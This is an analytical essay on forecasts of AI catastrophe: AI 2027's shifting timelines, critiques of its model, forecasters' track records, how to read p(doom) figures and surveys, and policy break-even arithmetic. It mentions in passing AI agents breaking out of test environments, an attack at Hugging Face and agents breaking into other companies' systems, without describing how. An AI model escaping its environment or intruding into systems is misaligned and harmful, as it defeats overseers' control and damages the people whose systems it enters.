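News coverage left out most of this. In January 2026, after the team published longer forecasts, the Irish Examiner ran *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which contrasted 2027 with new dates in the 2030s. eWeek reported in *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* that the team had thought the change "would likely occur by 2027".

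AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors in similar articles from several newspapers. Journalists had compared the old modal year with a different statistic from a new model, and had attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller change. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. The team deserves some of the blame, since it put a year in the title of *AI 2027* and didn't display its medians prominently.

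In his November essay, Pinker correctly quotes the phrase "modal (most likely) year", which referred to the arrival of the AI. The killing in the story comes in mid-2030. But Pinker quotes the phrase while discussing Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction, and adds that 2027 is about six weeks away, so a reader could easily conclude that Alexander expected everyone to die in 2027.

### A curve that ran to infinity

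In June 2025 a blogger and computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized the calculation behind the dates in detail, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The AI Futures Project had tried to estimate when AI would do an AI researcher's programming far faster and more cheaply than a person. One of its methods used METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of task that AI can complete with a given success rate. A task's length is the time it would take a skilled person. In early 2025, the time horizon for 80% success was about 15 minutes.

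The team gave roughly 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling of this figure takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so in less than four years the curve reaches tasks of infinite length. The starting point doesn't appear in the sum. An AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work in 2025 would reach infinity on the same day. As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a while, but then it needs evidence for its shape, and titotal found very little.

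The critique also showed that a graph the team had shared widely didn't come from its model. titotal then drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's 11 data points, if you accept some reason for ignoring the points that don't fit. The dates they give for the arrival of superhuman programmers range from mid-2026 to never.

Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted several mistakes, including the graph, and awarded titotal $500 for finding them. They stood by their main conclusion, that superhuman programmers by 2027 were "a serious possibility", and argued that nobody had published a better model. Corrections to the model helped push Lifland's median forecast for AGI back two years that July.

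The critique seriously weakens the calculation. The dates depended mostly on the forecasters' judgment, so anyone who trusted the dates because of the charts and code trusted them too much. The critique does much less to weaken the claim that AI might advance very quickly. Flaws in a model of when this will happen aren't evidence that it won't, and four of titotal's own six curves reach at least one of the team's thresholds before 2030.

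### Slower, then faster

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. It judged that the quantities it could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue slightly beat the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, reached only 74.5% by mid-2025, while the project had expected it to rise from 72% to 85%.

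The 65% figure depends on how you average the predictions. Weighting all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, but seven were about computing power, and the team didn't want those to dominate. The team graded most of its descriptive predictions as on pace, but admitted that some had been easy because they were already true at publication. Ideally, forecasters wouldn't grade themselves, though this team chose the averages that made it look worse.

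Forecasters in general overestimated progress on the same programming test. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

The team's medians for AGI have moved a long way over the years:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
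|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The forecast dates then began to move earlier again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly further in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also acknowledged that nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of programming, or whether any finite one would.

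The large change came on November 10, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

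Their main evidence was METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, as described in a Chinese news report on the former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo's change of mind. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* had placed that speedup five months later.

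This is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, but it covers only one company, and METR called the 80% a guess. The public version of its report also omits the evidence that extra computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. METR's figure of 1.9 could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. One of their new forecasts uses only the runs of the same model that match METR's finding. If the model was wrong about the speed-up, it may also be wrong about what follows. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that one forecast.

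It is reasonable to change a forecast when new evidence arrives, and people who mocked the team for lengthening its timelines should have expected that it might shorten them again. But in about eighteen months, the team moved its dates two or three years later and then back again. Anyone who relies on these dates should allow for an error of at least two or three years.

### How to score a track record

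A fair score of a person's track record covers all the dated, specific predictions they made before the answer was known, including the misses. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, scores its own forecasts this way. It made 69 from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% if partly right forecasts get half credit.

Whether 48% is good depends on how hard the questions were. Someone who makes only safe predictions can score 100%, so it helps to compare each prediction with what other informed people expected at the time. Some predictions can't be scored yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, who forecast AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open models would fade), two open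 and two too early to grade. It also lists what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do should be kept apart from forecasts of the harm it will cause. Here are some from both sides of the dispute:

| Who and when | Prediction | About | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology will arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity | Capability and harm | The technology didn't arrive |
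| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI will surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Capability | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI will beat people at the strategy game Diplomacy in 2025 | Capability | It happened in 2022 |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda will surge | Harm | It hadn't by April 2025 |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | At least a 16% chance that AI will reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Capability | It happened in 2025 |
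| Pinker, 2022 | Larger language models will still fail at simple sums | Capability | Wrong |
| Alexander, 2022 | Larger language models will overcome such failures | Capability | Right |
| Pinker, 2023 | "I doubt it will improve exponentially" | Capability | Too vague to score |

The sum was how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another. GPT-3 got it wrong, but GPT-4 got it right. Alexander quotes Pinker's predictions to embarrass him, so they aren't a full record. But they show that Pinker repeatedly took a model's current failures as a guide to what later models would be unable to do. That is a good reason to discount his views on what AI won't be able to do next, but a weaker reason to discount his views on whether capable AI would seize power.

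Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the earliest predictions in the table, and he later abandoned them. They still count, because critics are right that he has been confident and wrong about dates, including a date for the end of humanity. His 2022 forecast did better. Paul Christiano, who disagreed with him about how suddenly AI would improve, gave the same outcome a probability of about 8%, roughly half of Yudkowsky's. That likelihood ratio of about 2 is modest evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date, so nobody can score it in the same way.

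### From capability to catastrophe

Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions have impressed many people, and Astral Codex Ten calls them a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. But he expected a surge in propaganda that didn't come, and AI mastered Diplomacy about three years earlier than he expected. Someone can forecast AI capabilities very well and still be wrong about their effects on society.

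Prominent people who warn of AI doom may also underestimate harms. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2025 chatbots in public use would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Then Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project lists this as a possible miss, because it's unclear how much users provoked the behavior.

Suppose you think there is a 40% chance that companies will build superintelligence by 2040, and a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do. Your overall estimate of catastrophe is 4%. Now a forecaster with an excellent record on capabilities persuades you to raise the 40% to 80%. Your overall estimate doubles to 8%, but raising the first number alone could never take it past 10%. To go higher, you would need a reason to raise the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe, and a record of predicting test scores is little evidence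 about that.

A record of accurate capability forecasts is some evidence for a forecaster's warnings about danger, because a person who has repeatedly understood how AI develops may also understand its dangers better than someone who hasn't. Such a record should also worry you a good deal if your main reason for calm was that AI would never get this far. Accurate forecasts of smaller harms would be better evidence. If someone had predicted how often agents would break out of their test environments, and what they would do next, that record would be much more directly relevant to loss of control.

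### The prophecies that failed

In April 2026 Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gave a broader reason for doubt. Since the First World War, people in Western countries have expected technology to destroy civilization through industrial warfare, nuclear weapons, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming, but civilization has survived. The magazine concludes that people look for such apocalypses much more often than they happen.

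This works best as a base rate, the share of similar cases that turned out a certain way. One simple rule for estimating a chance from a run of failures, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is

(successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

The rule gives 1 in 7, or about 14%, for five fears and no apocalypses, and 1 in 52, or about 2%, for 50 separate prophecies. The argument can therefore justify a low starting estimate, but how low depends on which cases you think are similar, and the rule never gives zero. Nuclear war and severe warming are still possible, so it's too early to count them as failed predictions.

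Palladium accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately, but its larger point is about how such fears spread. If the public will always believe in some technological doom, the popularity of AI doom is little evidence for it. This is a good reply to anyone who cites opinion polls as proof of danger, but it doesn't address an argument about gradient descent or a record of what agents did at Hugging Face.

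One objection to the base rate is that nobody would be left to record a correct prophecy of extinction. Every generation that looks back will find a perfect record of survival, however large the risks it ran. This weakens the argument, but survival is still some evidence that the risks were low. A prisoner who survives a firing squad couldn't have observed his own death, yet he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The objection also doesn't apply to most of the failed prophecies, which predicted famine, war or collapse that many people would have lived to describe. For example, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s, and they didn't.

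Another objection is that some dangers shrank because people acted on the warnings. Palladium notes that fear of industrial warfare led to the League of Nations and to a treaty limiting the number of warships. Those measures didn't prevent the Second World War, which killed tens of millions of people without ending civilization, so the ozone layer is a better example of success. Chemists warned in the 1970s that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy it, and scientists found a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed to cut production of the gases, and the layer is slowly recovering.

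That warning wasn't a false alarm, because people could measure the damage before they acted and the treaty dealt with its cause. Without evidence of that kind, anyone can excuse a failed prediction by saying it frightened people into behaving better. If governments slow AI development and nothing terrible happens, doomers will say the slowdown worked and skeptics will say it was never needed. The only way to tell who was right will be to compare what each side predicted the AI systems of the time would do with what those systems did.

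## How to read a stated probability of human extinction

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on many different days, you can check whether it rains on about one in ten of them. Nobody can check a probability of human extinction this way, because humanity can go extinct only once. Survival wouldn't refute a 10% estimate either, since a 10% chance of extinction means a 90% chance of survival.

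A p(doom) is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence is 10% is about as confident of catastrophe as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. The number reflects how worried the person is, but doesn't measure anything about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate journalists often quote, told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

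### Six figures that look alike

| Who | Figure | Outcome | Time span | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20%, or above 50% | Human extinction or a similar "existential threat" | Not stated | June 2024 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | September 2025 |
| Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Alexander | 20–33% | Human extinction | Not stated | September 2026 |
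| Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Catastrophe; in his book, everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence | Not stated | Undated |
| LeCun | Below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | Not stated | April 2024 |

Only Hubinger gives a time span, so you can't tell whether Hinton is more worried than Hubinger. A 15% chance over a century means a much lower yearly risk than an 11% chance over a decade. Amodei's estimate also covers a broader outcome than Hubinger's, and the forecast in Yudkowsky's book is conditional.

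Some of the disagreements are real despite the missing details. Alexander's lower figure is 2,000 times LeCun's upper limit. If the danger were the same every year, the two estimates could agree only if Alexander's covered a period more than 2,000 times as long as LeCun's.

Hinton's two figures are both genuine. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes his personal estimate of "more than 50 percent". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives 10–20%, his estimate after allowing for other people's views. Both are reasonable to report, but they have different uses. If you average estimates that several experts have already adjusted toward each other's, you count some opinions more than once.

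### Turning ten years into one

Converting estimates to a yearly rate makes different time spans easier to compare. If the chance of extinction is 10% over ten years and the danger is the same every year, the chance of surviving each year must give 90% when multiplied by itself ten times. The yearly risk is therefore

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

A 10% chance of human extinction within ten years works out at slightly more than 1% a year, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before. A 10% chance by 2100 works out at only about 0.14% a year.

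A constant rate is probably wrong for AI, though. It makes extinction as likely next year as in 2036, but Hubinger is worried about systems that nobody has built. If the same ten-year risk were spread evenly over only the last five years, the yearly risk in those years would be about 2.1%. The risk after the ten years is also unclear. Extending the 1.05% rate for a century gives a 65% chance of extinction, but the danger might fall sharply once people had learned to control superintelligence. The yearly figure is useful for comparing two estimates, but it is a poor guide to the risk in any particular year.

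### Surveys that asked for a probability

From June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and subject experts to estimate various risks and try to change each other's minds. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people being left. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

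Estimates varied widely around those medians, with the middle half of the AI experts ranging from 0.25% to 12%. The gap between the groups also extended beyond AI. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert across all subjects gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. The superforecasters also underestimated progress in AI, giving a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result in mathematics that came in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. That error makes their estimate of the risk from AI somewhat less credible, though it is little evidence about whether capable AI would kill people.

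A year later, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, described by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. When asked how likely it was that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", the median respondent said 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome this bad. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

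| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Same | 3% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 of the AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 people attending a summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
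| Harvard event, published 2026 | Members of the audience | Almost the same as AI Impacts | Between 40% and 60% |

The two newest results show how much the estimates depend on who answers. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 5% to 95% among people attending a summit on existential risk. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so this group's 25% isn't a probability that everyone dies. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for AI Impacts' researchers. People who attend events about extinction are more likely than others to worry about it, and the Harvard question also added the word "unimpeded". The results therefore don't show that researchers in general have become ten times as worried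 since 2023.

### The 3% who named extinction

In April 2026 *Nature* reported that about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry. The figure comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London. They asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by topic. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of them, behind malicious use at 10.6%, misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%.

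The London survey's result is compatible with a median probability of 5%. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is certain to spread misinformation might name misinformation as the bigger worry. Similarly, most people would probably name money or their health before a house fire, but they still buy fire insurance. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% but worried more about something else, the share naming extinction in the survey would have been 0%.

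The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Alignment and control were mentioned by 4.0%, and disempowerment by 1.0%, but these figures can't simply be added together because some answers fell under several headings. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Even so, most researchers named something else, which is good evidence against the idea that the whole field is preoccupied with extinction, but not evidence that they consider extinction impossible or too unlikely to matter.

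The survey was also out of date by the time it made news, because the researchers had answered it in June and July 2024, about two years before the Hugging Face attack.

### What wording and response rates do

AI Impacts gave different versions of its question to randomly chosen groups, so we can see how much the wording matters. The median answer was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from any future AI advances, and 10% when the question covered only cases where humans couldn't control the AI. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, so naming a cause seems to have raised the estimates. In a 1982 study, forecasters similarly gave a higher probability to a break in US-Soviet relations when the scenario included a Soviet invasion of Poland.

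The researchers' dates depend even more on how the question is worded. They gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance that by 2116 they could do every job. The dates are 69 years apart, though the two achievements are nearly the same. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of extinction risk could easily come from the wording of the questions.

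Reporting can also change the meaning of an answer. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The two are different because someone could be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" while also being sure that those people will be wrong.

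Low response rates create a different problem, because the people who answer may not resemble those who don't. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that matches the 7,595 people who started its survey out of 99,516 invited. It analyzed only 4,260 responses, or about 4% of those invited, which is the rate AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives when comparing the two surveys.

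AI Impacts tried to limit the problem by paying respondents and leaving extinction out of the invitation. It also separately analyzed respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so people already deeply worried about AI probably didn't produce the headline result. The agreement between people who had barely considered the subject and everyone else is good evidence that unease is widespread among AI researchers, but it only weakly supports 5% as the right number.

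Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that it encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. His criticism is fair when people treat the median as a finding about AI. The survey is better evidence against the claim that hardly anyone in the field takes extinction seriously.

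### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who view AI as a "normal technology", think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for this risk.

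One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. Car insurers use records of past accidents, but nothing in history closely resembles losing control of a superintelligence. Another way is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI and governments will develop, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment. In the persuasion tournament, the estimates of an AI expert near the top of the range and a superforecaster near the bottom differed by a factor of at least 100.

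They add that a good track record can't settle who is right, because ordinary forecasts barely test a person's judgment of very rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. Under one common scoring method, telling them apart with confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts. The second forecaster could put a one-in-a-million risk at 1% and still have an excellent record. This is a strong argument against trusting anyone's choice between 1% and one in a million. It matters less for someone who says 50%, because a forecast that high usually implies that alarming events will happen before extinction, and predictions of those events can be scored.

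Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a guess, because it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept.

The main reply is that a government that states no probability still acts on an implicit one. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, writes in the FAQ that policy decisions are already "big bets on guesses about the future". Narayanan and Kapoor themselves forecast that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, asks how large that increase would be. She argues that numbers are clearer than phrases such as "very unlikely", which people interpret very differently.

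Numbers also make mistakes easier to catch, as Hickman's example shows. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million, thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the power grid, and would raise that estimate of the risk to one in a thousand if this happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, so the skeptic's overall estimate must be at least ten times what they said. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the skeptic had only called the risk "negligible".

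Others reject numbers. Big Technology, a newsletter, called the risk "completely unquantifiable" in September 2026 and argued that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, explains why past data is a poor guide. A trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the systems people fear.

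If the risk can't be quantified, nobody can call it low either. Big Technology partly accepts this, saying that dismissing the fears completely would be unwise. People who distrust the numbers still compare risks. LeCun told Axios that any guess is a wild one, then said that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, which puts an upper limit on his estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government shouldn't put a survey's 5% into a calculation as if someone had measured it, but leaving it out doesn't make the decision neutral, as their critics point out. A sensible way to use the numbers is to ask how high the risk would have to be to justify a policy, then see whether that level is plausible.

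### If an aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of crashing

To show how large a 10% risk is, Axios asks readers to imagine that, just before takeoff, Boeing's head of safety puts the odds of disaster with the company's future planes at one in ten and admits that nobody there has worked out how to prevent it. Almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane. The comparison is useful for anyone who hears "10%" as "probably fine", and it rightly places the danger in a future model rather than the plane on the runway.

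The comparison with aircraft misleads readers about where the number comes from. An aircraft crash rate would be based on tests and many flights, so a rate of 10% would mean that about one flight in ten crashes. Hubinger's 10% is a belief about something that will happen once or not at all, and he knows far less about it than an engineer would know about an aircraft with a measured 10% failure rate.

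A nervous passenger can also stay at home, whereas nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence, so the AI risk is harder to justify than the comparison suggests. However, stopping one AI company may not remove the danger as grounding the aircraft would, because its rivals may take over the work. People's tolerance for risk also depends on what they stand to gain. Someone with a fatal disease might accept a treatment with a 10% chance of killing them, so a person who expects AI to save many lives could accept more risk than an airline passenger would, though it is harder to say whether they may accept it on behalf of everyone else.

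### Comparing policies at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

A published p(doom) may already reflect the expected effect of the policies you are trying to judge. As a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out, if everyone expected engineers to deflect an approaching asteroid, the estimated chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be a terrible mistake to cancel the mission for that reason. The useful figure for judging a new policy is the risk if governments do nothing new.

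Suppose, to keep things simple, that only deaths matter and that extinction would kill the 8 billion people now alive. A policy saves more lives than it costs, on average, if the risk is above

break-even risk = lives the policy costs ÷ (share of the risk it removes × 8 billion)

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would otherwise prevent 2% of those deaths, a five-year halt in its development would cost about 6 million lives. All the figures for the policies below are invented:

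| Policy | Share of risk removed | Lives it costs | Break-even risk | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing and incident reports | 2% | 50,000 | 0.03% | Worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Five-year halt that every country obeys | 50% | 6 million | 0.15% | Not worth it | Worth it | Worth it |
| Five-year halt that many developers evade | 5% | 6 million | 1.5% | Not worth it | Not worth it | Worth it |
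| Five-year halt that puts a reckless developer in the lead | None; it adds risk | 6 million | None | Not worth it | Not worth it | Not worth it |

People who put the risk at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% can both support the first policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies like this, which help even if the risk is negligible. But a reader of their essay asks whether policies should also be adequate if the risk is high. Testing that removes 2% of a 10% risk leaves 9.8%, so a policy everyone can accept may still be far too weak.

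The case for a halt depends as much on whether countries would obey it as on the probability of extinction. By the table's figures, someone who puts the risk at 1% should support a halt that works and oppose one that many developers evade. Two people who both say 10% can reach opposite conclusions about a halt if one of them expects it to let a reckless developer take the lead. Anyone who accepts the table's figures for an effective halt, and opposes it only because of the deaths it would cause, must think the risk is below 0.15%, even if they never state a number.

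Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such arithmetic because a probability nobody can verify determines the result. Müller and Spielkamp distrust it for much the same reason. The calculation also leaves out freedom, the danger of giving governments too much power, and the value of future generations. It is more useful for finding out what a policy depends on than for making the final decision.

A government can end a halt to AI development if the danger turns out to be small, but nobody can undo an extinction, which is a reason for caution. A halt isn't fully reversible either, since people could die waiting for medicines it delayed, and an agency set up to police the world's computing might be hard to abolish. Preparing for a halt would sacrifice much less than imposing one. Governments could, for example, work out how to verify that other countries had stopped, then wait for better evidence. Someone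 who can't decide whether the probability of extinction is 0.1% or 10% has good reason to support such preparations, provided they could be ready before the danger arrived.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that avoiding extinction requires halting the race to superintelligence through coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. It cites Amodei's estimate, a 20% estimate from Yoshua Bengio and the AI Impacts survey as support, although these don't all describe the same outcome. The case for the agreement also needs an estimate of how much it would reduce the risk, which a p(doom) can't provide.

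## How much the speaker's motives, expertise and circle should count

A speaker's motives can be a reason to trust their testimony less, but they can't refute an argument or a measurement. If a tobacco company publishes a study concluding that its cigarettes are harmless, its profits are a good reason to check the study closely. Somebody still has to do the checking, because nobody can tell from the profits whether the study contains an error or where it is.

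The speaker matters most when testimony is the only support for a claim. Anyone can examine Carlsmith's six premises without knowing who wrote them. But when Samuel Marks reported that senior staff at Anthropic worry more than junior ones, outsiders had to take his word for it. The same is true when someone states a probability of extinction without an argument.

Bayes' rule applies to testimony as it does to incidents. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, and an insider warns you about it. If the insider would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 3 and your estimate should rise to 25%. Then you learn that the insider is paid to frighten people and would have given the warning 90% of the time in either case. The ratio falls to 1, and your estimate should return to 10%. It shouldn't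 fall below 10%, although people who expose a motive often talk as if they had shown that the danger is imaginary.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, makes the bluntest version of this charge. When an interviewer asked her in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) whether the apocalyptic warnings are an economic strategy, she said yes. In her view, they persuade people that the companies have a supertechnology and that they should buy it soon.

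Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be sincere and still advertise the product, "intentional or not", because an AI powerful enough to wipe out civilization also sounds capable of handling work emails.

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls the warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that both feeds hype and feeds on it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He thinks the risk serves to justify building the technology, because conscientious people can claim they must build it before worse people do. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions are beyond everyone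 else, and that the men now seem to believe it.

Only Bender's version suggests that the companies may not mean what they say. If Serazio, Seymour and Ball are right, people in the industry believe their own warnings, and the question is whether those beliefs are correct.

If AI companies' warnings are a planned sales campaign, you would expect them to please investors, to appear when the companies need money, and to come with proposals for rules that hurt rivals more than the company proposing them.

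Warnings of AI doom are much older than the AI companies' plans to sell shares, though the timing of recent warnings can look suspicious. Serazio notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar share sales, and Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, while it was preparing for one. But Yudkowsky was giving warnings when he had no product to sell. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith quotes a profile of Sam Altman from 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released. Altman listed "A.I. that attacks us" among the disasters he was preparing for, and said he had guns, gold and gas masks.

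Seymour's partial answer is that fear of AI was useful even then. It helped justify founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. So the early dates show that the share sales didn't create the warnings, but the warnings may still have helped people raise money. The summer of 2026 was also when AI agents broke into other companies' systems, so honest people would have sounded unusually alarmed at about the same time as dishonest ones. The timing is therefore weak evidence for either side.

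The warnings' effect on investors is better evidence against a planned campaign. Big Technology argues that the warnings could lead to pauses in building data centers just when AI companies need rapid growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter concludes that if this is marketing, "it's a massive failure". Smith compares the companies to a salesman whose microwave has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying the human race.

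The public was already hostile to the industry's expansion. Fortune (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 64% of respondents said that building data centers rapidly is not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity rates. Opinion had turned in February and March, months before Coxon resigned, so his warning didn't cause the hostility. A company that wanted permission to build more data centers therefore had little reason to make people worry about extinction too. Still, Big Technology was predicting harm to the companies and hadn't measured any, and even if the warnings did backfire, they may have been part of a campaign.

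The evidence on regulation is harder to interpret. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which here means frightening governments into passing rules that a large company can afford and its smaller rivals can't. In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have a way to slow down or briefly halt work on the most advanced AI, Scientific American reported. An article that month, *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, suggested that any market leader would want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but said Anthropic's leaders "seem sincere".

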